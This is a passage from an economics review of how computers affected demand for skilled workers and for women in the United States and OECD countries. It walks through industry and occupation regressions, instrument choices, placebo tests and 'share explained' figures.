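The manufacturing figures also show how researchers arrive at claims about the share of a trend that computers explain. Computers' average share of investment rose by 0.031, from 0.026 in the 1970s to 0.057 in the 1980s. Multiplying this increase by the coefficient of 2.862 gives 0.089, so the regression predicts that the non-production share should have grown 0.089 points a year faster in the 1980s than in the 1970s. Its growth actually rose by 0.249 points a year, from 0.126 to 0.375, so the predicted increase is 36% of the actual one.

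Even if the coefficient measures a true effect, its standard error makes the share uncertain, with a range from 20% to 51% at two standard errors either way. With controls for trade and capital but not productivity growth, the coefficient is 2.497 and the share is 31%.

The choice of trend matters even more. Each "predicted" figure in the table below is a coefficient multiplied by the growth in computers, and all are in percentage points a year.

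| Industries | Trend to explain | Actual | Predicted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 191, whole economy | Rise in graduates' share of jobs, 1979–1993 | 0.357 | 0.329 | 92% |
| 41, mostly private | Speed-up in graduates' wage-bill share, 1960s to 1970s | 0.297 | 0.116 | 39% |
| 41, mostly private | Speed-up in graduates' wage-bill share, 1970s to 1980s | 0.185 | 0.315 | 170% |
| 450, manufacturing | Speed-up in non-production wage-bill share, 1970s to 1980s | 0.249 | 0.089 | 36% |

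The 92% refers to a whole trend and the other three figures to accelerations, so they measure different things. The 170% arises because computer investment per worker grew about eightfold from the 1970s to the 1980s, while growth in graduates' share accelerated only moderately. Since the predicted acceleration is far larger than the actual one, either something else offset part of the effect, the true coefficient is smaller, or computer investment grew more slowly than the official prices imply. Autor and colleagues warned that errors in adjusting computer prices for quality could distort these comparisons.

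For the 1960s, the same arithmetic absurdly attributes 64% of the rise in graduates' wage-bill share to computers that industries adopted between 1984 and 1993. The share rose by 0.233 points a year in the 1960s, and subtracting the timing regression's constant of 0.085 leaves 0.148 points attributed to computers.

The best-known estimate is from the 1997 working paper, where Autor and colleagues wrote that computers may "explain" as much as 30–50% of the increase in the growth rate of relative demand for skilled workers since 1970. The article they published a year later drops this estimate from its abstract and reports only the narrower results of almost 40% and about one-third. The second result depends on what the article calls the "rather strong assumption" that the coefficient is causal. NBER's summary for general readers, *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, was less cautious,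 concluding that the computer revolution explains the growing wage gap "to a substantial extent".

The 30–50% is a share of the increase in demand growth after 1970, not of all the growth in demand. In the published figures, with σ at 1.4, relative demand grew by 2.45 log points a year before 1970 and by 3.99 a year afterwards. The increase is 1.54 log points a year, and 30–50% of that is 0.46–0.77 log points, or 12–19% of the growth in demand after 1970.

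Computers' estimated contribution to demand growth would, however, be very large relative to the rise in the college wage premium. The relative supply of college equivalents grew by 3.45 log points a year after 1970, almost as fast as demand. The premium rose by the small difference between them, divided by 1.4, or about 0.39 log points a year. If demand had grown by 0.46 to 0.77 log points a year less and supply had grown at the same pace, the premium would have stayed roughly flat or fallen slightly. The same estimate can therefore support the claim that computers explain less than a fifth of the growth in demand for graduates but nearly all of the growth in the premium.

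The size of the acceleration is disputed, since most of it disappears if the comparison leaves out the 1940s. In *Long Run Changes in US Wage Structure*, Goldin and Katz concluded that relative demand for educated workers did not shift especially fast after 1980, and that pay gaps widened because growth in the supply of skills slowed. Katz co-wrote both works. If there was little acceleration, the 30–50% of it attributed to computers is also small.

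Mishel, Bernstein and Schmitt (1997), in *Did Technology Have Any Effect on the Growth of Wage Inequality*, went further, arguing that the working paper offered no direct or indirect evidence for a technological explanation of growing inequality. They pointed out that rising returns to education and experience account for only 30–40% of the growth in wage inequality, so fully explaining the college premium would still leave most of the growth unexplained.

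Their own regressions nevertheless confirmed that, from 1963 to 1994, graduates' share of jobs grew faster in industries where computer capital per worker grew faster. Mishel and colleagues found that the influence of technology increased between the 1960s and the 1970s but not afterwards, so it does not match the timing of the rise in the college premium.

### What comparisons between industries leave out

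These regressions compare industries with each other, and the constant absorbs whatever is common to them all. A slope can therefore be a poor guide to what happens in the whole economy, even without reverse causation or omitted factors.

In a hypothetical town, banks and laundries employ 100 people each. Graduates hold 50 of the jobs in the banks and 10 in the laundries, which is 30% of all jobs. Over ten years, the town gains ten graduate workers and loses ten other workers. Computer use rises by 40 percentage points in the banks but not in the laundries, and the banks hire all ten extra graduates.

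Graduates' share of jobs rose by 10 percentage points in the banks and did not change in the laundries. The line through these two observations has an intercept of zero and a slope of 0.25 points per point of increase in computer use. Average computer use in the town rose by 20 points, which implies a 5-point rise (0.25 × 20) in graduates' share of all jobs. The share rose by exactly that much, from 30% to 35%, so computers seem to explain the entire rise.

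But the extra graduates came from the local college and would have been there without any computers. As long as they found work, their share of jobs in the town would have risen by the same 5 points. The computers affected only which employers hired them. The same objection applies to the 92% for the 191 industries, because graduates' share of all jobs depends largely on how many people finish college. Autor and colleagues observed that the constant in that regression was just 0.028, which implies almost no growth in graduates' share if computer use had stayed the same. That prediction fits a single industry that kept its old methods while others computerised, but not an economy in which nobody bought computers, because the graduates would still have needed jobs.

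The problem affects the wage-bill share less because that share also reflects pay. But graduates can move between industries, so their pay tends to rise or fall in all of them together, and the constant also captures most of that movement. If computers in banks push up graduates' pay across the town, the laundries may employ fewer graduates. That would make the slope steeper, even though part of the gap between the two industries would come from graduates leaving the laundries.

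The slope can also understate the effect of computerisation on graduates' share. Suppose a computerised payment network lets every business manage with fewer cashiers, whether or not it owns a computer. Graduates' share would rise everywhere, but the slope would not capture this increase. The slope is only loosely related to the national trend. In the 1990s, graduates' wage-bill share rose more slowly than in the 1980s, yet the slope was about twice as steep.

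### Occupations that use computers

Comparing occupations has the same limit, but it can show workers with computers taking over the work of colleagues in other jobs, a kind of spillover that can't be seen in industry averages. In the 1980s, desktop publishing software let graphic designers lay out pages themselves instead of sending sketches to typesetters. Employment grew among designers and fell among typesetters.

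Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, studied 317 American occupations from 1980 to 2013, using census data on hours and the Current Population Survey's question about computers. The model behind the estimates treats computers as a way to raise the output of each hour in an occupation. This makes the occupation's services cheaper, which has two consequences. Employers use more of those services in place of others, and if the final product also becomes cheaper, customers buy more of it. The equation is

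growth of hours = α × own computer use + β × industry computer use + other factors

Own computer use is the share of people in the occupation who use a computer, and industry computer use is the industry average, weighted by pay. In the model, α is positive if the elasticity of substitution between occupations is greater than 1. β is negative if employers switch between occupations more readily than customers respond to lower prices.

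Using a model without the term for industry use and controlling for how easily employers could move the work abroad, Bessen found that hours grew about 1.7% a year faster in an occupation with average computer use (42%) than in one with none. This difference is large because the average occupation grew by only 1.2% a year.

For the full equation, Bessen divided occupations by industry into 16,663 combinations. He estimated α at 2.39 (standard error 0.23) and β at −0.91 (standard error 0.47). Occupations therefore tended to grow more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers more, although this result is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

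On balance, average computer use was associated with growth of 0.45% a year. This net figure fell to about 0.1% and was indistinguishable from zero when Bessen left out the measure of offshoring or compared occupations only within the same broad industry group. It was negative in only one of the three wage groups Bessen compared, the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at −0.43% a year. In that quarter, 17% of workers used a computer, compared with 70% in the best-paid quarter.

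These numbers come from the October 2016 revision, the latest version. Bessen had already reported the same headline figures in May 2016, but older citations may give different ones. In the first version, from November 2015, Bessen estimated the growth associated with average computer use at 0.9% a year and the net figure at −0.07%. Much of the difference comes from the control for offshoring, without which the 2016 estimates are 1.06% and 0.11%, close to the original ones.

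To check which came first, Bessen tested whether computer use in one decade predicted growth in the next. It did, while fast growth did not predict later computer use. Economists call this Granger causality, but it shows only that one thing helps to forecast another. Bessen described the analysis as "not strictly causal".

In another, less favourable check, occupations where computer use rose faster did not grow significantly faster; only the level of use was associated with growth. Bessen interprets this to mean that people who already have computers keep benefiting from better software. But the result would be the same if computers were common in professional and managerial jobs that were growing for other reasons.

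The evidence on graduates is more consistent. Graduates' share of hours grew by 0.45 percentage points a year more in an occupation where everyone used a computer than in one where nobody did, a difference of about 15 points over the 33 years. The standard error was 0.04, and the association was positive in all three decades. The association was nearly as strong, at 0.41, in occupations where fewer than a tenth of the jobs required a degree.

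That last finding has two possible explanations. Employers may have wanted graduates in these jobs because they learn new systems faster, or there may have been too many graduates for the jobs that needed them, so some took jobs that didn't. Bessen used wages to distinguish between the two, since a surplus of graduates should not raise wages. Among occupations that seldom required a degree, computer use was associated with a much faster rise in graduates' share where wages were also rising, which points to employer demand.

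## Computer use and women's employment and hours in the United States

American women were taking jobs in growing numbers long before offices had computers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has figures back to 1948 on the share of women and men aged 16 and over in work. The table combines these figures with women's hourly pay as a percentage of men's, which Nedelkoska and colleagues calculated from Census Bureau data for nearly all industries outside public administration.

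| Year | Women in work | Men in work | Women's pay relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 32.0% | 82.0% | 70.4% |
| 1960 | 35.5% | 78.9% | 68.4% |
| 1970 | 40.8% | 76.2% | 67.8% |
| 1980 | 47.7% | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| 1990 | 54.3% | 72.0% | 74.6% |
| 2000 | 57.5% | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| 2010 | 53.6% | 63.7% | 82.8% |
| 2019 | 55.4% | 66.6% | 83.1% |

Women's employment grew fastest in the 1970s, by 6.9 percentage points, when PCs were still rare. It grew by 6.6 points in the 1980s and 3.2 in the 1990s, then peaked in 2000, even though employers kept buying computers. On timing alone, computers explain the trend for women no better than the trend for graduates.

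Changes in women's relative pay help distinguish growth in the supply of women workers from growth in demand for them. In the 1950s and 1960s women's relative pay fell as more of them took jobs, which is what would happen if only supply were growing. In the 1970s their employment grew even faster but their relative pay held steady, so demand for them was probably growing too. After 1980 their relative pay and employment rose together, which growth in supply alone can't explain. But these averages don't adjust for changes in women's schooling and experience, and they don't show whether the demand came from workplaces with computers.

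### Computers and physical strength

Weinberg argues that computers help women by making strength matter less, which can happen even if both sexes use computers equally well. For example, in a print shop where typesetters lift heavy trays of metal type, the average man might set ten pages a day and the average woman eight. If the shop buys computers and both then set thirty, women's output rises from 80% of men's to 100%, and an employer who used to prefer men at equal pay no longer has a reason to.

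Weinberg tested the idea with the Current Population Survey's October data, which include the question about computers, and its March data on employment and earnings. Weinberg decomposed the growth in women's employment and ran regressions across combinations of industry and occupation, such as clerks in insurance, and concluded that the spread of computers could explain more than half of the rise in demand for female workers.

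Lembcke's *Home Computers and Married Women's Labor Supply* (2014) summarises the result as showing that computer use accounts for over half of the growth in women's employment from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s. This is different from accounting for over half of the growth in demand for women's labour, because employment also depends on how many women want jobs.

An estimate of this kind depends on how much computer use grew, and there are no survey figures before 1984, so any estimate for the whole period has to assume a starting level. Women's share of all hours rose by 7 percentage points between 1975 and 1993. Suppose, for illustration, that this share rises by 1 point for every 10-point rise in computer use. By 1993, 46.6% of workers used a computer. If the figure was close to zero in 1975, computers would account for 4.7 of the 7 points, or 67%. If it was already 15%, they would account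 for 3.2 points, or 45%. Such estimates also have the same limits as the "share explained" figures for graduates.

The differences between groups fit the idea that computers helped women by reducing the need for physical strength. Weinberg found the largest effects among skilled blue-collar workers and workers with less than a college education. If women had gained mainly because they were better typists, the largest effects would be expected in offices. Nedelkoska and colleagues also found that physical work declined more in occupations where computers became important, with a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations between the two ends of their computerisation scale.

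The skilled trades cannot have contributed much to the national growth in demand for women. Computer use among blue-collar workers rose by only 10 percentage points between 1984 and 1993, compared with 28 points among white-collar workers. Very few women entered the trades. Mechanics and repairers made up 0.4% of employed women in 1970 and 0.3% in 2019. In 2024 women held 222,000 of the 4.9 million jobs in installation, maintenance and repair, or less than 5%. If computers do account for over half of the growth in demand for women, most of their contribution must have come through other work, much of it in offices, where physical strength already mattered less.

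Weinberg also suggested that computers may help explain a puzzling finding in other research, that highly skilled women appeared to be substitutes for less skilled men. If computers raise demand for these women and lower it for these men, employers may seem to be replacing the men with the women even though the two groups do quite different work.

### Occupations before and after computers

Employing women may also have led employers to adopt computers. If women are better suited to working with computers, an employer who has hired many women has more reason to buy computers. Nedelkoska and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using records from before computers were common.

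From 1939 the US government published the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which helped employment offices match people to jobs. Nedelkoska and colleagues digitised five versions, the last from 1991, and linked the job descriptions to O*NET and census data. This let them follow 585 occupation groups, 282 of which had enough data for the main employment regressions.

The regressions use O*NET's rating of the importance of computers, rescaled to run from 0 (not important) to 1 (extremely important). The outcome is the change in women's share of hours worked in an occupation between 1970 and the average of 2000, 2010 and 2019. All the regressions control for women's share in 1970, and most also control for the change in women's average working hours, because long hours keep many women out of some occupations.

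For their first instrument, Nedelkoska and colleagues trained a language model on modern job descriptions and computer ratings. They then applied it to job descriptions from 1965 to estimate how likely workers in each occupation would have been to use a computer if they had had one. These estimates predict later computerisation well.

The second instrument is based on the tools each occupation used in the 1940s, according to government manuals of the time. Occupations that used typewriters, calculators or drawing instruments tended to computerise heavily later, while those that used cranes, hoists or tractors did not.

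| Regression | Coefficient on computerisation (standard error) |
|---|---|
| No instrument | 0.341 (0.062) |
| Instrument: predicted computer use | 0.467 (0.075) |
| Instrument: 1940s tools | 0.423 (0.089) |
| Predicted use, without farming and manufacturing | 0.474 (0.083) |
| Same, with growth in women's college share held fixed | 0.397 (0.120) |
| Predicted use, change in women's share 1940–1970 | −0.014 (0.092) |

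A coefficient of 0.467 means that women's share of hours rose by about 47 percentage points more in an occupation where computers became extremely important than in one where they stayed unimportant. The last row is a placebo test for a period when computers could hardly have had an effect, and its coefficient is close to zero. This is a better result than Autor and colleagues got for graduates, whose share was already growing faster in the 1960s in the industries that later adopted computers.

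The instruments deal well with reverse causation, because women who took jobs after 1970 cannot have changed a job description from 1965. They are less able to rule out other causes. Occupations that used typewriters in the 1940s differed from those that used cranes in many ways besides their later computer use. If anti-discrimination law or the growth in women's education opened up white-collar careers after 1970, women's share would have risen in the same occupations, and the placebo test would still have shown no effect. Nedelkoska and colleagues decided against using the tasks of the 1960s directly as an instrument because women may prefer some kinds of work to others, but their predicted computer use comes from descriptions of those same tasks, so the same objection applies.

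The estimates are also too large to take literally as a national effect. Nedelkoska and colleagues put computerisation across the economy at 0.70 in 2019. Multiplying this by their preferred coefficients, 0.423 and 0.474, gives a rise of 30 to 33 percentage points in women's share of employment, but the actual rise was 13.5 points. Computers could "more than explain" the increase only if women's share would otherwise have fallen by at least 16 points, even though more and more women had been taking jobs for decades.

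A more likely reason for the excess is that the slope also reflects women changing occupations. A woman who becomes an accountant instead of a machine operator raises women's share in one occupation and lowers it in another. Both changes make the slope steeper without adding to women's employment.

Women's share of an occupation also doesn't show how many jobs women lose when the whole occupation shrinks. Secretaries, stenographers and typists fell from 12.6% of employed women in 1970 to 3.3% in 2019, but if nearly all the remaining secretaries are still women, women's share of the occupation has hardly changed. Over the same years, managers rose from 4.4% to 9.8% of employed women, and workers in business administration jobs from 0.6% to 4.7%. The share of employed men who were managers barely changed, from 11.7% to 11.8%.

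### How demand for women can rise while the pay gap widens

An imaginary firm employs ten men and ten women and pays them equally for the same job. Engineers earn $20 an hour and everyone else earns $10. Six of the men and two of the women are engineers, so men average $16 an hour and women average $12, or 75% of men's pay.

When the firm adopts computers, it wants more engineers and promotes one woman from another job, which raises women's average pay to $13, or 81% of men's. But computers also make engineers more productive, and their pay rises to $30. Men now average $22 and women $16, or 73% of men's average. Although women have gained a good job and higher pay, the gap is wider than at the start because most of the engineers are still men.

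Nedelkoska and colleagues call the first change the employment channel and the second the pay channel. Using the logs of occupational pay, they calculate that women's average pay relative to men's rose by 13.4% between 1970 and 2020, and they divide this rise into four parts.

| Source of change | Contribution to women's relative pay, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Employment channel: moves between occupations linked to computers | +3.3 |
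| Pay channel: pay growth within occupations linked to computers | −5.8 |
| Other moves between occupations | +1.9 |
| Other pay growth within occupations | +14.4 |

The parts compound, so they do not add up exactly to 13.4. On these estimates, computers widened the gap by about 2.5 points on balance, although the gap narrowed considerably over the period. Most of the narrowing came from women's pay catching up within occupations for reasons that the computer measure does not capture.

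Two differences explain the pay channel. As in the imaginary firm, pay grew faster in computerised jobs that men traditionally held, such as engineering, than in those that women held, such as clerical work. Men also gained more from computerisation than women in the same occupations. The evidence for this second difference comes from separate regressions of men's and women's pay growth on computerisation across 266 occupations. Standard errors are in brackets.

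| Regression | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No instrument, starting pay held fixed | 0.852 (0.113) | 0.887 (0.128) |
| Same, with change in working hours held fixed | 0.784 (0.113) | 1.075 (0.121) |
| Instrument: predicted computer use | 1.069 (0.153) | 1.467 (0.257) |
| Instrument: 1940s tools | 0.673 (0.174) | 1.309 (0.234) |
| Predicted use, pay growth in 1940–1970 held fixed | 0.591 (0.190) | 0.990 (0.246) |
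| Same, without farming and manufacturing | 0.859 (0.122) | 1.330 (0.143) |
| Placebo: pay growth in 1940–1970 | 0.091 (0.132) | 0.418 (0.083) |

The coefficients are in logs, so the coefficient of 0.859 for women means that their inflation-adjusted hourly pay grew about 136% more over the whole period in an occupation where computers became extremely important than in one where they stayed unimportant. For men, the coefficient of 1.330 means about 278% more.

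Men's coefficient is higher than women's in every row, but men's pay fails the placebo test because it was already growing faster before 1970 in the occupations that would later computerise than in other occupations. The difference between men and women is 0.33 over 30 years in the placebo row, compared with 0.40 over roughly 40 years for the same instrument in the computer era. Men's advantage in these occupations therefore grew about as fast before computers as after.

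Holding earlier pay growth fixed should correct for this, and a difference of 0.40 remains. But if the two estimates are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.31, so chance could explain it. The difference becomes clear only when Nedelkoska and colleagues also leave out farming and manufacturing, at 0.47 with a standard error of about 0.19. The 5.8-point widening is weaker evidence than the movement of women into computerised occupations, which passes its placebo test.

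The pay results also make the employment results harder to interpret. If women's share of an occupation rises while their pay there falls relative to men's, the reason could be that more women want the job rather than that demand for women has risen. The demand index can separate these two explanations, given a value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between men and women.

With predicted computer use as the instrument, the estimates imply that women do 63% of the hours in an occupation with computerisation of 0.7 where they would otherwise do 30%. Their number relative to men is 137 log points higher and their relative pay is 28 log points lower, so relative demand has risen unless σ is above 4.9. With the 1940s tools as the instrument, their relative number is 124 log points higher and their relative pay is 45 lower. The threshold drops to about 2.8, slightly below the 2.9 that Bhalotra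 and colleagues estimated for well-paid occupations in Mexico. A rise in relative demand for women is the more likely reading, but extra supply could explain the second set of estimates.

### Was computerisation really zero in 1970?

The long-run estimates all assume that no occupation used computers in 1970, but small departures from this assumption may not matter much. If every occupation's computer use in 1970 was already a tenth of its later level, the true increase would be 10% smaller than the measured one, and the coefficient would rise from 0.467 to 0.519. The error would be serious only if a few occupations with unusual trends in women's employment already had high computer use in 1970.

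A bigger problem is that the assumption makes the change in computerisation equal to its final level. The regressions therefore show that women's share rose more in occupations that now use computers heavily. These may not be the occupations where computer use grew most after women began entering them. The distinction may matter, because in Bessen's occupational data hours grew faster where computer use was high, but not significantly faster where it was rising.

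O*NET has actual ratings for 2000, 2010 and 2019, so Nedelkoska and colleagues repeated the regressions with the measured change from 2000 to 2019. The coefficient for women's share of hours is 0.423, the same as one of the long-run estimates, but its standard error is 0.240, so the usual two-standard-error range runs from slightly below zero to 0.90. Computers were already common by 2000, which left less change to study. They also report that the predicted-use instrument is much weaker for this period in the pay regressions.

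The pay regressions for these years use no instrument. Their coefficients are 0.359 for women and 0.391 for men, each with a standard error of 0.119, so pay grew faster where computers became more important. But the difference between the sexes almost disappears in this period, the only one with measured changes in computer use. Either men's higher return occurred in the decades before 2000, or it comes partly from how the long-run regressions measure computerisation.

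### Using computers and building them

Women were still more likely than men to use a computer at work in 2001. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Over half of workers used a computer in 2001* (2002) reports that 59.9% of employed women and 47.9% of employed men did so, the same 12-point gap as in 1993. Women are a minority of those who write software or run computer systems. In 2024 they held 47% of all jobs but 26% of jobs in computer and mathematical occupations (about 1.7 million of 6.4 million).

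*Women, Automation, and the Future of Work* (Institute for Women's Policy Research, 2019) reports that women's share of workers in the three largest technical occupations fell over the previous 20 years, even though the number of women of colour in them grew substantially. These occupations are computer scientists and systems analysts, software developers, and computer support specialists.

The number of women in computer jobs can rise even as their share of those jobs falls. *Employed full time*, a data series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows 891,000 women working full-time in computer and mathematical jobs in 2000, 756,000 in 2006 and 1.7 million in 2025. Only 2.2% of employed women worked in these occupations in 2024, compared with 14.9% in office and administrative support. These occupations can have had little effect on the rise in women's employment, but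 they are well paid and so matter more for the pay gap.

In *The Rise of Programming and the Stalled Gender Revolution*, Cheng, Chauhan and Chintala (2019) measured programming separately from general computer use, such as email, word processing and spreadsheets. Using surveys from 1997, 2001 and 2003, they calculated the share of workers in each of 386 occupations who did each kind of computer work. They converted these shares into a programming score and a general-use score for each occupation, and applied both to pay data from 1994 to 2015. For example, lawyers score high on general use, and software developers on programming.

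Among college graduates, men moved steadily into occupations with more programming, while women's average programming score rose only a little. General computer use did not increase for either sex. Each occupation's scores are fixed, so these trends reflect only people moving between occupations, not any changes within an occupation, such as men taking over the programming and leaving other computer work to women.

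In some estimates, the pay premium for computer skills is larger for women than for men. With education, industry and other skills held fixed, an occupation one standard deviation higher on programming paid women about 5% more throughout the period, and men under 3% more. For general computer use, the premium in 2005–2015 was 17 log points for women and 5.5 for men. The Institute for Women's Policy Research, by contrast, found a 41% gap in the returns to digital skills, in men's favour. The size and direction of the difference seem to depend on which skills count as digital and which other factors are held fixed.

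Men's pay premium for programming was about 60% higher in 2015 than in 1994, while women's stayed flat. The pay gap among graduates fell from 23.7 to 19.9 log points. Cheng and colleagues calculated that the fall would have been 14.7% larger if men's and women's programming scores and premiums had stayed at their 1994 levels, though they do not present this as a causal estimate. That would have brought the gap to 19.4 log points. Among workers without a degree, whose pay gap narrowed more, programming made almost no difference.

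## Skilled labour in OECD countries: the same industries compared across borders

American data alone cannot rule out causes specific to the United States, such as the falling value of its minimum wage. Other rich countries had different unions, pay rules and trade over the same years. If the same industries shifted towards skilled workers there too, a purely American cause is unlikely, and a technology that all these countries adopted is a more likely one.

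### Why one country is not enough

Skill-biased technological change is any new method of production that raises the relative demand for skilled workers. One reason Berman, Bound and Machin gave for studying it abroad, in *Implications of Skill-Biased Technological Change* (1997), is that Swedish and British firms can buy the same machines as American ones. If only American industries had shifted towards skilled workers, new machines would be a doubtful explanation even in the United States.

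Their other reason comes from trade theory. In the standard model, a small country sells its goods at world prices that it cannot influence. If only Danish factories learn to manage with fewer unskilled workers, those who lose their jobs move to industries that need a lot of unskilled labour, such as clothing. These industries sell the extra output abroad at an unchanged price, so Danish wages need not change. But if factories in every rich country do the same, the extra clothing lowers the world price, and unskilled workers' relative pay falls with it. In this model, a technology that favours skilled workers equally in all industries can widen pay gaps only if many countries adopt it.

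The model also helps to distinguish the effects of technology from those of trade. Cheap imported clothing shrinks the clothing industry and moves production towards goods that need more skilled workers. This raises skilled workers' relative pay, giving every industry a reason to employ fewer of them, so the skilled share should fall within industries, whereas skill-biased technology should raise it. Outsourcing makes the two harder to tell apart because it also raises the skilled share within industries.

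### Factories in twelve countries

Berman and colleagues used United Nations data on 28 manufacturing industries in twelve of the richest countries. They counted non-production workers as skilled, as in the American factory data. This seems to be a fair approximation, since in American records that link workers to large plants, about 46% of non-production workers had at least a four-year degree in 1990, compared with 8% of production workers.

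The non-production share of jobs rose in all twelve countries in both the 1970s and the 1980s. In the 1980s, more than half of the rise occurred within industries in every country with suitable data except Belgium (49%). Over that decade, skilled workers' relative pay rose in seven of the countries, including the United States, Britain, Sweden and Japan. It stayed level in Germany and fell in Finland and Belgium. In most of these countries, employers hired relatively more skilled workers even though their relative pay had not fallen, which suggests that demand for them rose.

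In the two countries with plant data, shifts between factories in the same industry explain little of the move towards skilled labour. About 71% of the American increase from 1977 to 1987 happened inside individual plants, as did 83% of the British increase from 1984 to 1990. According to *The Evolution of Skills in OECD Countries and the Role of Technology*, an OECD working paper, skill upgrading in the 1980s also took place mainly within industries when services are included, though it was more apparent in manufacturing.

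The timing fits the computer explanation less well. In many of the countries, skill upgrading within industries was faster in the 1970s than in the 1980s. Berman and colleagues attribute this to a fall in the relative pay of skilled workers in most of these countries in the 1970s, which gave employers a reason to hire more of them regardless of technology.

To see whether the same industries shifted towards skilled labour in each country, they calculated how much each industry contributed to the within-industry rise of the 1980s and correlated these contributions between pairs of countries. Among the 36 pairs formed by nine countries, the correlation was positive in 34 and statistically significant in 13, compared with about two expected by chance. It was 0.76 between the United States and Britain, 0.73 between the United States and Denmark, and 0.80 between Denmark and Finland. Japan and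 Belgium fit the pattern poorly, with none of their correlations above 0.37.

Part of this similarity arises because an industry's contribution is the rise in its skilled share multiplied by its share of manufacturing jobs. Even if all industries upgraded at the same pace, the largest would contribute most, and many of the same industries are large in every rich country. Machinery (including computers), electrical machinery, and printing and publishing together made up 40% of the within-industry rise, but they had 27% of the jobs. Their skilled share therefore rose roughly 1.8 times as fast as that of the rest of manufacturing, a smaller difference than one might infer from the 40% alone.

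Case studies connect these three industries with microprocessors, which automated the control and monitoring of production lines. Berman and colleagues also visited factories, including a metalworking plant where each machine used to need its own operator, who watched it by eye. After the plant changed its system, one operator at a console controlled three machines, each running three times as fast as before.

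### How much trade could explain

Berman and colleagues estimated the role of trade using a calculation of the labour embodied in imports and exports. In American manufacturing from 1979 to 1987, trade could account for about 9% of the fall in production workers' share of jobs, and they attributed at least 70% to technology. They considered 9% a generous estimate for the OECD as a whole, because American trade with developing countries had grown much more than the average. In *Skill-Biased Technology Transfer*, Berman and Machin (2000) report that Adrian Wood, one of the strongest proponents of the trade explanation, had come to accept that trade accounted for at most 10% of the shift.

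The 9% is better supported than the 70% because it comes from recorded trade. The 70% is the part of the shift that took place within industries, all of which the researchers attributed to technology without using any data on computers or research.

Outsourcing is the main way trade could have contributed to that figure. Berman and colleagues estimated that outsourcing could explain about 16% of the shift within American industries between 1973 and 1987, and they thought this too high because many imported materials do not replace anything the buyer used to make. Feenstra and Hanson's regressions had attributed as much as 51% of the shift to outsourcing. Berman and colleagues thought this share improbably large because outsourcing was concentrated in a few industries. It could account for the whole shift away from production workers in car making, but car making contributed only 3% of the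 upgrading in manufacturing.

### Research spending in seven countries

Machin and Van Reenen (1998), in *Technology and changes in skill structure*, measured technology directly by R&D intensity, which is research spending relative to an industry's output. They compared broad industries in Denmark, France, Germany, Japan, Sweden, Britain and the United States over the 1970s and 1980s. Chennells and Van Reenen's survey of more than 70 studies, *Has Technology Hurt Less Skilled Workers?*, reports that the regressions relate changes in skilled workers' share of pay or jobs to R&D intensity. They control for capital, value added and imports, with imports from OECD countries entered separately from other imports.

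Skilled workers' share grew faster in research-intensive industries in all seven countries, and the association was statistically significant in each. By a rough calculation, technology accounted for a third or less of the change in the United States and Britain, and for far more elsewhere. An earlier study of four countries, Machin, Ryan and Van Reenen (1996), put the figure at about a quarter in the United States and Britain and at "a substantial part" in Sweden. Measured technology therefore explains least in the two countries where pay gaps widened fastest. In the working-paper version of the seven-country study, Machin and Van Reenen linked some of the unexplained change to the decline of unions.

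R&D intensity measures where technology is developed, which is often not where it is used. A bank, for example, may do almost no research but use many computers that rely on Intel's research. R&D intensity is also linked to skilled pay by construction, because about half of research spending goes on staff. An industry that expands its research will therefore spend more on graduates' pay even if nothing changes in its factories. However, Chennells and Van Reenen argue that reverse causation is less of a problem for R&D than for computer purchases, because a firm can postpone buying PCs more easily than it can restructure a research programme.

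The seven-country result concerns technology in a broader sense, although later writers sometimes list it among the evidence on computers. The evidence on computers came from separate national studies, which Chennells and Van Reenen summarise. In France, Goux and Maurin compared 35 industries from 1982 to 1993. Industries that persistently tended to employ more professionals and administrators used more computers but fewer robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Goux and Maurin doubted that technology explained much of the French shift. In Britain, Haskel and Heden found that skilled employment grew faster in plants that invested in computers, although they had computer data for only two years.

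### ICT capital in eleven countries

Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen (2010), in *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?*, included computers directly in the international comparison. They used EU KLEMS data for 1980 and 2004 on the United States, Japan and nine countries in western Europe. After merging industries where a country's data were too coarse, they had 208 observations, each an industry in one country. These figures are from the working paper; the study appeared in a journal in 2014.

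Their measure, ICT intensity, is the yearly cost of using ICT capital as a percentage of the industry's value added. On average it doubled, from 1.8% to 3.6%. They also split workers into three education groups instead of the usual two. The highly educated are mostly college graduates, and those in the middle group mainly have a high school diploma, a vocational qualification or some college. Between 1980 and 2004 the highly educated group's share of the wage bill rose from 14.3% to 24.3%, the middle group's rose from 51.1% to 59.8%, and the least educated group's fell from 34.6% to 15.8%.

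The next table shows the changes for some of the industries in percentage points, averaged across the eleven countries.

| Industry | ICT intensity | Highly educated | Middle group | Least educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | +11.2 | +19.6 | −8.2 | −11.3 |
| Post and telecommunications | +8.8 | +17.2 | +1.9 | −19.2 |
| Electrical and optical equipment | +3.8 | +14.6 | +6.2 | −20.8 |
| Business services | +2.0 | +18.1 | −7.1 | −11.0 |
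| Textiles, leather and footwear | +1.4 | +8.2 | +17.3 | −25.4 |
| Construction | +0.9 | +4.0 | +16.2 | −20.2 |
| Agriculture | +0.3 | +5.1 | +21.8 | −26.9 |

Industries with more growth in ICT intensity generally shifted more towards highly educated workers. Business services are an exception. They shifted nearly as much as finance, although their ICT intensity grew less than a fifth as much.

The regressions estimate the change in each group's wage-bill share, in percentage points, for every 1-point rise in ICT intensity. Except in the first row, they control for growth in value added and other capital. Regressions covering several countries also include a constant for each country, which absorbs nationwide changes such as an expansion of universities. Standard errors are in brackets.

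| Regression | Highly educated | Middle group |
|---|---|---|
| All industries, no controls | 0.72 (0.18) | −1.01 (0.30) |
| All industries, with controls | 0.47 (0.15) | −0.65 (0.20) |
| Same, with the group's 1980 share held fixed | 0.42 (0.15) | −0.42 (0.13) |
| Continental Europe only | 0.51 (0.17) | −0.62 (0.19) |
| United States only | 1.33 (0.53) | −1.60 (0.45) |
| Farming and manufacturing only | 1.29 (0.32) | −2.88 (0.84) |
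| Instrument: US ICT intensity in 1980 | 1.22 (0.53) | −0.74 (0.57) |
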